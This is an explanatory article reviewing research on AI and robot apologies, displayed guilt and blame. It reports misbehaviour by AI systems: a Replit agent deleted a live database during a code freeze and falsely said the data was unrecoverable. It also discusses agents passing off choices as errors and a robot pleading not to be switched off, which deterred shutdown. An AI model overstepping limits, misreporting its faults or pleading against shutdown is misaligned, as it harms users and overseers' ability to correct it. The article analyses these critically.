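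The anger at Echo also faded. When participants chose a power-up again in the sixth and ninth rounds, those who had seen delight were no more likely to immobilise Echo than those who had seen dismay. Before the ninth round, participants had also watched Echo receive a power-up and spare them.

### A risk taken on purpose

Echo broke its promise only to annoy its opponent. *Trust violations due to error or choice* tested a more defensible decision. Its 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, each carried out two reconnaissance missions in a computer game. A partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, guided them past hidden explosives. In each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone, and the partner later explained why.

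In one mission, the partner said it had failed to advise correctly: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged, without apologising, that it had exposed the participant to danger. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

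| Explanation | Rating | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed an error, its ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity all rose, and the last two almost returned to their starting levels. After it explained its choice, only ability recovered, while benevolence fell further. Participants also liked the partner less. Yet their orders were to search the area thoroughly and as quickly as possible, so the partner had been pursuing one of the mission's aims.

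The recovery in perceived ability after the error is hard to justify. A partner with a weak sensor will probably miss the next explosive too, and nothing in the explanation suggested that anyone had fixed the sensor. Some participants seem to have judged the partner separately from its equipment, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The explanation of the choice was more useful in one respect, because it showed participants that their partner would accept a risk to them when time was short, so it was reasonable to rate the partner lower for benevolence.

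Every participant heard an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one. The contrast between the two explanations is more reliable because everyone heard both and the researchers varied the order. The partner revealed its priorities only after the explosion, and the researchers suggest that this lack of openness may have kept its integrity ratings lower. Announcing them at the start might have made the choice easier to accept. Soldiers might also judge the choice more leniently than students would.

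Participants had to follow the partner throughout, so the experiment could not measure reliance. When asked whether they would take the partner on another mission, they gave somewhat higher ratings after the error, but the difference was not significant.

Esposito and colleagues also describe a study of 1,565 people in which participants assigned a robot less moral blame for a deceptive act when it justified the act by saying what it wanted. This fits the theory of Malle and colleagues that a good reason can excuse an intentional act. The guide's reason may have failed because it put the mission ahead of the listener.

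### An incentive to call choices mistakes

Whether a failure was a mistake or a choice affects what people should do about it. Suppose an AI agent is updating a shop's website and skips a slow backup to finish sooner. The update goes wrong and a day's orders disappear. If the agent reports that it skipped the backup to save time, the owner can forbid that or stop setting it tight deadlines. If it apologises because the backup "failed", she may spend the afternoon inspecting backup software that works, and the agent may skip the backup again the next time it is short of time.

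Suppose the company trains the agent on how much customers say they trust it after a failure. If customers respond as the students did, reporting an error will earn at least as much trust as reporting a choice on all three ratings, including ability. Training would then make the agent report errors more often, whether or not the reports were true. This could happen without the model or the company intending to deceive anyone. Employees who write a robot's apologies by hand and keep the versions customers like best could produce the same result.

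This is an inference from how people responded, since none of these experiments trained a system on trust ratings. Sebo and colleagues raise a similar concern about design, warning that a robot that passes off a failure of integrity as one of competence, or the reverse, may mislead people about what it can do and what it intends. Rewarding a model for reporting its own faults accurately would discourage such misrepresentation.

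A false claim of error could also backfire if people discovered the truth. In the accountant study, people who learned that a denial had been a lie trusted the candidate less than if he had apologised. Each participant in the driving study heard only one lie and one response to it, so the study can't show how people would react to a second false warning. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes experiments with repeated failures in which denials were consistently the least effective response. It also reports that people saw less integrity in a human-like robot than in a machine-like one that gave the same apology, denial or promise. People may be less willing to accept a malfunction as an excuse when the robot looks like a person.

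Repeated errors can also expose a lie, because deliberate errors tend to serve a purpose. An assistant that lies to slow drivers down will report police who aren't there, but won't stay silent about police who are. Suppose a faulty sensor makes both kinds of error equally often. Five errors in a row are then 32 times as likely to all be false reports of police if the assistant is lying than if its sensor is faulty. But some faulty sensors produce only false alarms, so to be sure, a driver would need a record of what the sensor detected before each warning.

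## A robot that says it feels guilty

A robot that has made a harmful choice can also express guilt about it. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, an account of doctoral research by Marieke Wieringa, reports that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretends to be in distress. If people also feel sorry for a robot that seems to suffer over its own wrongdoing, they should blame and punish it less.

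But displayed guilt could also increase them, because it implies that the robot understood the norm it broke and could have acted differently. Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes a similar argument, that people are more likely to hold a machine morally responsible if it seems aware of its situation and able to act freely and intentionally.

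Lee and colleagues ran three studies with Nao, a small humanoid robot, to learn how a robot's emotional behaviour affects blame and punishment. In the first two, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched videos of the robot online and answered its questions. In the third, 106 people in the Netherlands each sat alone with the robot while experimenters controlled it from another room.

### The robot and the miners

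The robot told a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to kill one person to save several. It said it had been inspecting the rails in a coal mine when it saw a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. It could flip a switch to send the train onto a side track, where the train would kill one other miner. The robot asked participants what they would do, then told them it had not flipped the switch. Earlier research had found that people expect robots to save the larger number, so Lee and colleagues chose the ending that participants were likely to consider worse.

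Half of the participants, chosen at random, heard an unemotional robot say that one person had lived, four had died, and flipping the switch would have changed the outcome. The other half heard a remorseful robot say that it regretted not saving the miners and felt "guilty and ashamed about that". In the videos, the remorseful robot also looked down and its eyes glowed blue to suggest sadness. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much blame and how much punishment the robot deserved. They also rated its agency and its experience, which the paper calls patiency.

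| Study | Agency: unemotional robot | Agency: remorseful robot | Experience: unemotional robot | Experience: remorseful robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, online | 3.95 | 5.08 | 2.72 | 4.06 |
| Dutch, online | 3.87 | 5.04 | 2.06 | 3.68 |
| Dutch, laboratory | 3.80 | 5.02 | 2.20 | 3.79 |

Expressing guilt made the robot seem more capable of feeling. It also made the robot seem better at things like remembering, by almost as much. The expression of guilt could therefore have both evoked sympathy and made the robot seem more responsible. The two robots also differed in what they admitted. Saying it felt guilty implied that the robot's act was wrong, whereas the unemotional robot acknowledged only that a different act would have had a different outcome.

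### Perceived mind and punishment

In their main analysis, Lee and colleagues tested whether participants who saw more agency or experience in the robot gave it more blame or punishment, regardless of which robot they had met. They used regression, which estimates how each of several factors relates to an outcome when the others stay the same. The table gives the p-value for perceived mind as a whole, which covers agency, experience and their interaction together.

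| Study | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| American, online | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| Dutch, online | 0.30 | 0.049 |
| Dutch, laboratory | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Perceived mind predicted punishment online but not in the laboratory, and it did not reliably predict blame in either setting. The paper's title, *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, refers to this pattern. Although the title could suggest otherwise, participants in the Dutch online study gave the robot a higher average rating for blame (2.59) than for punishment (2.18), with both near the bottom of the scale.

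The contrast between blame and punishment also depends on the analysis. When Lee and colleagues accounted for whether participants would have flipped the switch themselves, perceived experience predicted blame as well among the Americans, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). It still did not predict blame among the Dutch participants.

According to the abstract, people may punish a robot because it seems to lack emotion. Most of the regression results suggest the opposite. In the further analysis of the American data, people wanted to punish the robot more when they saw more feeling in it (a coefficient of 0.76 for experience) and less when they saw more agency in it (−0.65), with the other perception held constant in each case. Sympathy for a feeling robot should have made the experience coefficient negative, and holding a capable agent responsible should have made the agency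 coefficient positive.

Perhaps people see little point in punishing something that cannot suffer. Or some participants may have gone along with the story and rated both the robot's feelings and the punishment it deserved fairly high, while others saw it as a machine and rated both low. The negative coefficient for agency is harder to explain. People who see more feeling in a robot probably tend to see more agency in it too, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression and can make the coefficients unstable.

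The American results can be used to estimate what the display would do to punishment if perceived mind really caused the differences. The remorseful robot scored 1.13 points higher on agency and 1.34 points higher on experience:

(−0.65 × 1.13) + (0.76 × 1.34) ≈ 0.28

The result is in log-odds, the units of this kind of regression. It means the odds of a higher punishment rating would rise by about a third. The effects of agency and experience would largely cancel out, leaving a small increase that could easily be due to chance.

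The claim in the abstract rests on the Dutch online study, where agency and experience interacted. The paper gives the coefficient for experience as 0.008 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 2.90. An estimate cannot lie outside its own interval, so 0.008 is presumably a misprint, and the middle of the interval suggests a value of about 1.66. The coefficient for the interaction was −0.30, so the link between experience and punishment weakened as perceived agency increased:

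effect of one more point of experience = 1.66 − 0.30 × agency

This assumes that the researchers entered the ratings without rescaling them. The effect is 0.50 at the unemotional robot's average agency and 0.15 at the remorseful robot's. It becomes negative only above an agency rating of about 5.5, so only people who saw a great deal of agency in the robot wanted to punish it less when they saw more feeling in it. Lee and colleagues add that people who gave the highest and lowest punishment ratings drove the interaction. When they tested agency and experience separately, neither was related to punishment (p = 0.86 and 0.96).

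### Compassion in the laboratory

Lee and colleagues suggest that people in the laboratory may have been less willing to punish the robot because they were less anonymous. They had met the experimenters and may have felt that they should not harm the experimenters' property. The participants may have differed in other ways too. In the laboratory, 71 of 106 (67%) said they would have flipped the switch, compared with 35% of the American and 25% of the Dutch participants online. The gap between the two Dutch groups is surprisingly large, and a coding error that reversed some of the answers could also explain it.

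The laboratory study gives the most direct evidence about sympathy, because participants rated their own emotions before and after meeting the robot. Their compassion rose by an average of 0.89 points with the remorseful robot and 0.32 with the unemotional one. They also felt closer to the remorseful robot (2.83 against 2.17). However, blame and punishment were correlated with changes in anger and disgust (between 0.26 and 0.40) but not with changes in compassion. The robot's remorse had no detectable effect on anger or disgust.

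People in this study felt some compassion for the robot but did not judge it more leniently. Even the difference in compassion could be due to chance, because the researchers tested many emotions and the evidence for this difference was only moderately strong (p = 0.037).

### The missing comparison

Lee and colleagues do not report, for any of their three studies, whether participants blamed or punished the remorseful robot less than the unemotional one. This comparison would show the effect of the display most directly, because participants were randomly assigned to one robot or the other. Their regressions instead compare people who saw different amounts of mind in the robot, and those people may have differed in many other ways. Someone who enjoys science fiction, for example, might be more likely both to see feelings in a robot and to imagine punishing it.

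Even this comparison could have missed a modest effect. With about 53 people in each group and ratings spread as widely as these, the averages would have to differ by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale to be statistically significant. The studies provide good evidence that saying "I feel guilty" changes how people see a robot's mind, but they don't establish whether it changes how much people blame the robot.

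Any such change in blame would probably be a distortion, because both robots had made the same choice as far as anyone could tell. It is less clear whether a change in punishment would be one, because the purpose of punishment may be to prevent a repeat. Regret would be a reason to punish the robot less if it meant that the robot would flip the switch next time. But the remorseful robot did not say what it would do next time, and its expression of guilt was scripted.

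### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, compared blame directly, but for a machine that sounded human without expressing guilt. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. An experimenter read the voice's script aloud to people in the nameless self-driving car, so both groups received much the same information.

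Near the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and struck the participant's car. The researchers had designed the crash to be almost unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. Participants then rated how responsible their car, its designers and its manufacturer were. They also imagined the same crash in the real world and rated how strongly they felt that the car should be destroyed and that its engineer and manufacturer should be punished. The researchers combined these six ratings into one score, with zero as the average across all participants.

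| Car | Perceived mind (0 to 10) | Blame score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.63 | −0.60 |
| Self-driving | 5.86 | 0.47 |
| Self-driving, with name and voice | 7.30 | 0.11 |

Participants blamed the self-driving car less when it had a name and a voice (p = 0.03). This does not clearly support the idea that people are lenient towards a machine that seems to have feelings, because the questions about the car's mind were almost all about agency. Participants rated the car's intelligence, its foresight, its ability to plan a route, and how well it could "feel" its surroundings. Even "feel" here is closer to sensing than to emotion.

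Waytz and colleagues had predicted less blame for a different reason. A car that seems to have a mind also seems more competent, and when either of two drivers might be responsible for a crash, people tend to blame the one who seems less competent. Participants did trust Iris more on the study's overall measure. They also stayed calmer in the crash, judging by their heart rates and how startled they looked on video.

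An apparent mind can therefore reduce blame without evoking sympathy. It might also increase blame if the car had caused the crash, since a competent driver should have been able to prevent it, but Waytz and colleagues did not test such a crash. Participants blamed the self-driving car more than the ordinary one, which fits the view that agency brings responsibility. This is weak evidence, though, because they drove the ordinary car themselves.

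The name and voice had no bearing on who had caused the crash, so their effect was a distortion, even though it moved participants towards the correct view that the other driver was at fault. The scores don't show how far participants were from that view to begin with, because a score of zero means average blame rather than no blame. The researchers also combined responsibility with punishment, and the car with the people who made it, so the result can't show whether the voice reduced blame for the car, its manufacturer or both. General Motors paid for part of the research.

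### Paying to punish an algorithm

Participants in Lee and colleagues' studies only rated punishment. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports experiments on what people do when a machine wrongs them and how they feel after punishing it. More than 6,000 people took part, according to *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026). Participants became about as angry at unfair algorithms as at unfair humans, and they gave up their own money to retaliate about as often.

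People will evidently punish a machine even if it doesn't seem capable of suffering. They generally see little capacity for feeling in AI systems, so if they punished only things they thought could suffer, they should have retaliated less against the algorithms. This makes it less likely that participants in the miners studies gave low punishment ratings simply because they thought the robot could not feel.

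Retaliation need not mean blame, however. In the ultimatum game, often used to study unfairness, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Someone might refuse a bad offer to punish the proposer, or because they dislike accepting an unfair share from anyone. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally played the same way against humans and algorithms, but gave up more money when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings. They may have wanted to be generous to that human or to deny them an unfair gain, but in both cases they were thinking about the human rather than the algorithm.

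Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were even more forgiving after an explanation of how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data. Discrimination by a loan officer suggests prejudice, and people may doubt that an algorithm can have such a motive. An unfair offer, by contrast, costs its recipient money whatever the motive. The explanation reduced anger without any show of emotion, and it gave people relevant information about the cause of the discrimination.

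### Whether punishment satisfies

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offences but doubted that this would deter future harm or give the machines what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need in order to pay damages. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) discusses a possible "satisfaction gap", in which punishing an AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied.

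Eng and Yam found mixed evidence for such a gap. In their first main study, people felt that less justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Two later studies replicated only some of their findings. A fourth study tested two possible reasons for the gap. People may punish to make an offender suffer or to send it a message, and a machine may seem unable to suffer or to understand the message.

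People felt more strongly that justice had been done when the machine responded to punishment by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers. A machine that sounds hurt seems to have suffered from the punishment, and one that promises fairer offers seems to have understood why it was punished. In the miners studies, the robot expressed guilt before anyone judged it, so the two sets of experiments concern different effects. A machine's apparent suffering could make punishment more satisfying without making people less inclined to punish.

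People can check whether the algorithm keeps a promise to make fairer offers, but an algorithm that sounds hurt can still make the same unfair offer to the next person. Lee and colleagues suggest that robots' emotional displays could help when a machine causes harm and no person seems to be at fault, because victims would at least receive an apology or some sign of remorse. They acknowledge that the robot could become a scapegoat. If hearing a machine that sounds hurt makes victims feel that justice has been done, they may stop asking whether anyone has corrected the algorithm.

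## Chatbots that apologise for harm their makers must answer for

Most of the experiments so far asked people only about the robot. A commercial chatbot has a company behind it, and in two well-documented incidents the public saw a chatbot express regret before the company had responded.

### A coding agent that "panicked"

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain language. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing without his permission. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

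Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes some of the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions, which he asked after finding the damage. When he asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, it confirmed this, listed the lost records, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". He asked it to score its bad behaviour, and it gave itself 95 out of 100. When he pressed it for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent had also written an apology email at Lemkin's request on the eighth day, before the deletion, and he thought the email contained lies or half-truths.

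SaaStr's account points to the design of the platform, whereas the agent's claim that it panicked suggests a capable worker who briefly lost control. Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so the agent could reach the real records whenever it worked on the app, and the platform could not enforce a code freeze. An agent without access to live records can't delete them, whether or not it panics. The agent also said it had acted after its database queries came back empty, which was more useful because an engineer could check it against the logs.

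The agent also wrote that the data could not be recovered, which was false, and Lemkin got it back. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him. The message's remorseful tone fit a permanent loss and so may have made the false claim more believable, but one case isn't enough to establish that it did.

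Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said within days that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports, and the company began automatically separating testing databases from live ones. It also started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Replit's documentation now describes one database for the published app and another for the editor.

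Journalists assigned responsibility in different ways. The San Francisco news site SFist (2025) wrote in its headline that the agent "panics", and Tom's Hardware wrote that the platform appeared to have "gone rogue". The Stack wrote in its headline that a "vibe coding CEO" deleted the database (vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI), and in its article criticised Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's claim about recovery. All these outlets also quoted Masad, so readers of the agent's confession could also learn that the company had called the deletion unacceptable and was changing its product.

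### An apology on request

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025 it began fulfilling many requests to alter photographs other people had posted, often by putting women in bikinis or underwear. On 28 December it posted a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it later put at 12 to 16. Three days later a user asked it to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok's reply expressed deep regret, described "a failure in safeguards", and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

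Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) records that another user asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology" about the same incident. Grok wrote, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Only the request had changed, so neither reply was evidence of regret or indifference at xAI.

xAI itself answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". X made its first official statement on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026) (the abbreviation stands for child sexual abuse material) reports that the statement offered no apology for how Grok worked. It warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

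Meanwhile Grok kept producing images. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in an earlier nine-day period. On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users. The following week it announced that nobody would be able to prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

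By then many outlets had reported Grok's replies as if they were company statements. Newsweek's headline began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* attributed the admission to X. But Gizmodo told readers that Grok had written the apology in response to a user's prompt and that xAI had not issued it, and Reuters later changed a headline that had begun "Grok says".

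The journalist Parker Molloy argued in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* that these headlines let the people who built Grok avoid responsibility. The reaction at the time gives this argument only limited support. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that Britain's communications regulator contacted X and xAI within days, India ordered X to review how it governed Grok, and Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X. Malaysia's regulator investigated users as well as the company. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors* reports that members of the public who saw the apology blamed xAI's developers and Musk.

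The headlines may have misled readers more about whether anyone was fixing the problem. Someone who read that Grok was "urgently fixing" it would reasonably have thought that xAI had acknowledged a fault and begun repairs, but the company had announced neither. In early January, days after those reports, Wired counted at least 90 images from Grok of women in swimwear or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to Techdirt. This is a distortion as defined at the start, although it concerns the company's response more than its blame.

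The dispute over responsibility later reached the courts. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was also facing suits that argued the company was responsible. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that they had removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Rankin (2026) also quotes the companies' response in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. SpaceXSI, the Musk company now responsible for AI, blamed "bad actors" and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections.

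Jones alleges a deliberate choice, but Grok's apology described a failure of safeguards, which sounds like a mistake. If he is right, the apology was wrong about the most important fact. People in the experiments on broken promises were more forgiving of mistakes. Nothing suggests that Grok had information about why xAI set its safeguards as it did, so its apology can't help a court decide whether Jones is right.

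### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

American juries in injury cases often divide fault by percentage, which affects who pays and how much the victim receives. An AI system can't be a defendant, so if jurors consider it at fault, its share has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who that share goes to.

In the study, 199 Americans recruited online acted as jurors. Each person judged two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000 and nobody involved in the lawsuit had intended the harm. In one story, which resembles the shop owner's case, an electronics retailer and a restaurant owner share a server. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, without mentioning the retailer's data. The system finds the server full and deletes old orders without asking. The retailer, who had ignored two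 emails recommending backups, sues the restaurant owner and the company behind the AI.

Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so in 37% of judgments about the deleted orders, but only 10% of judgments about a man who harmed his kidneys by fasting after an AI had given his friend a safe diet plan. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deletion because it hadn't checked with anyone, and put no separate blame on the company. Another gave it 35%, but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

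In a story, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. Three jurors happened to start with the same division of fault, giving the author 10%, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, their answers diverged. The last two columns apply a common rule to those answers, under which the victim's own share reduces the compensation and each defendant pays only for its own share.

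| Juror | Author | Company | Editor | Most the author can recover | If the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B divided it among the author, the editor and the company in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C raised the author's and the editor's shares and reduced the company's to less than it had been when the AI was also blamed. Although all three jurors had agreed at first, the author would recover $15,000 less under juror C's division than under juror A's, and $25,000 less if the editor couldn't pay.

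Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean the movement of the AI's fault to the victim or user, and they measure it against two standards. If the company should take on all of its AI's fault, as an employer answers for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of 97 cases (73%). This count includes juror B, who didn't change their view of the three parties relative to one another. If the three parties' shares should instead stay in the same proportions, blame leaked in 26 of 95 cases (27%), and the victim's share was too high in 13 of those.

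The lower figure is the better evidence that removing the AI changed how people compared the others. But it counts the cases with leakage, not the amount of leakage in each, and jurors such as A moved fault towards the company, so it doesn't show that companies benefit on average. Everyone also answered the two questions in the same order, so some jurors may have changed their minds on a second look. A group that never had the option of blaming the AI would have helped to separate this from the effect of removing the AI.

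Blame shifting to users resembles what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs too much of the blame when the system fails. The Stack's headline about Lemkin is close to an example, since he had not known that testing and live data shared a database. The term fits people who deliberately asked Grok for illegal images less well.

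The law can limit the cost to victims. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. The company would then owe the author $75,000 even on juror C's figures, and even if the editor could not pay. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for companies and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. It would not help when fault shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 cases. Some jurisdictions give nothing to a victim who is even 1% at fault, so the author would get nothing there on any of the three jurors' figures.

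Jurors rarely adjusted their findings to get the victim paid. In a final round, the researchers explained the compensation rules and showed jurors how each division of fault would affect the payout. Some jurors learned of rules with thresholds, such as one that bars compensation for a victim who is 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned of rules without thresholds. One juror lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, which preserved the right to compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

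### Whether a mind in the machine shields the company

If people blame an AI system more when they see a mind in it, an emotional apology could cost victims money. Joo's study, described earlier, found that participants who saw more mind in an AI assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such pattern. The fault jurors assigned to the AI correlated at 0.12 with how much agency they saw in AI systems and at 0.11 with how much experience, and either correlation could easily be due to chance. However, the jurors were asked about the AI systems they used in daily life, not the one in the story, and two thirds of them rated those systems' capacity to feel pain and pleasure at zero.

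Other results conflict too. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, review one study in which people gave more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency, whether human, computer or robot. In another, participants blamed a robot about as much as its surroundings when told it had no autonomy, and almost as much as a human colleague when told it was autonomous.

The way researchers ask about blame can itself make blame appear to shift. When participants must divide 100% among several parties, any blame they give the AI reduces someone else's share. If they rate each party separately, they can blame the AI and still hold the company fully responsible. People may also judge blame and payment differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and others in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers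 to pay more.

### A robot that takes the blame

A machine can also draw blame to itself by saying it was at fault. In *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021), 60 people at a Dutch university each played a game with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an experimenter controlled from behind a screen. Each pair took turns counting objects in pictures, competed against other teams, and always came sixth. Pepper then said "Oh no, we came in sixth" and added either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". Scores on a laptop showed which of them had done worse, so players could see whether Pepper was right.

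In the next round, the pair had to decide whether black or white covered more of each picture. Pepper contradicted the player on four of the five pictures, and the researchers counted how often the player accepted Pepper's answer.

| Measure | Effect of Pepper blaming itself instead of the player | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | Higher | below 0.001 |
| Trust in its character | Higher | 0.005 |
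| Willingness to work with it again | Higher | 0.012 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant difference | 0.135 |
| Following its answers | No significant difference | 0.068 |

Whether Pepper blamed the right party made no significant difference to any of these measures. A false confession therefore seems to have worked about as well as a true one, though each of the four groups had 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

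The advantage of self-blame may come more from the rudeness of blaming the player than from any appeal of its own. Almost everyone whom Pepper blamed reacted with indignation, while most people ignored it when it blamed itself and a few felt sorry for it. The study had no comparison group in which Pepper blamed nobody. Whom Pepper blamed had no clear effect on trust in its performance, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that players judged its manners separately from its ability to count. But a company could still gain from a chatbot that readily takes the blame if customers are more willing to keep using it.

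van der Hoorn and colleagues didn't ask how much players blamed Pepper, themselves or the people who had programmed it. They also didn't vary its emotion, since it exclaimed "Oh no" to everyone. The AI systems in Nguyen and colleagues' stories showed no emotion at all. That study varied whether jurors could assign fault to the AI and which rules on compensation they learned, but the AI was present in every story. Ashktorab and colleagues did vary the emotional content of a chatbot's apologies, but measured which ones people preferred, not whom they blamed. Lee and colleagues varied a robot's remorse but asked only about blame and punishment for the robot.

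None of these studies tested whether a chatbot's emotional apology reduces the blame people give its maker. An experiment could describe the same harm to every participant and randomly assign whether the chatbot reports it plainly or with remorse. Participants would rate separately how much they blame the chatbot, the company and the user, and decide how much each defendant should pay in damages. Another group could read the same apology from the company, to test whether it matters who apologises.

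### Admissions that help people find a fault

An AI system's admission can also direct attention to its maker. In its answers to Lemkin, the Replit agent listed what it had deleted and which instructions it had broken. Lemkin posted screenshots on X, and Masad began his public response by saying that Replit had seen the post. The dramatic wording probably helped the story spread, since newspapers seldom report a routine database error. The agent's display of emotion may therefore have increased the pressure on Replit to change its product.

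Grok's apology also contained some usable facts. While xAI was silent, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) quoted the apology for the date of the image and the girls' estimated ages, and warned readers that a user had requested the apology. A reporter could check those details against Grok's public posts, but the claim that xAI was reviewing the problem needed confirmation from xAI.

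Ashktorab and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, in which the speaker is the party responsible. A chatbot may be able to give the facts, but it can't commit a company to a refund or a new safeguard. The practical benefits of an admission come mostly from the facts, which a system can report without saying that it panicked or feels regret. In one conversation, Replit's agent correctly reported what it had deleted but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and it sounded equally candid both times. After the incident, SaaStr advised companies to verify independently anything an AI tells them about recovering data, and to keep backup procedures that don't depend on information from the AI.

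## A robot that asks not to be switched off

A system can also display emotion just as someone is about to stop it. If the display makes people hesitate or change their minds, it affects oversight directly, because oversight includes the ability to stop a system that is doing harm.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people, almost all students, the chance to switch off Nao, the type of robot that Lee and colleagues also used. Each participant spent about ten minutes with it, first planning a week's activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot. It was sociable with about half of the participants, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and purely functional with the rest, only recording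 their answers.

A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that saving the data might take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For 42 people, the robot stayed silent. For the other 43, it said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and told them it was scared it would not get light again.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not (2%). The difference is too large to put down to chance, but with 43 people, the true share who would leave a pleading robot on could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Those who did switch off the pleading robot waited an average of 10.0 seconds after it finished speaking, while people with a silent robot waited 4.7 seconds.

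| Earlier conversation | Robot's response | Average wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | Plea | 6.2 |
| Sociable | Silence | 5.1 |
| Functional | Plea | 14.4 |
| Functional | Silence | 4.3 |

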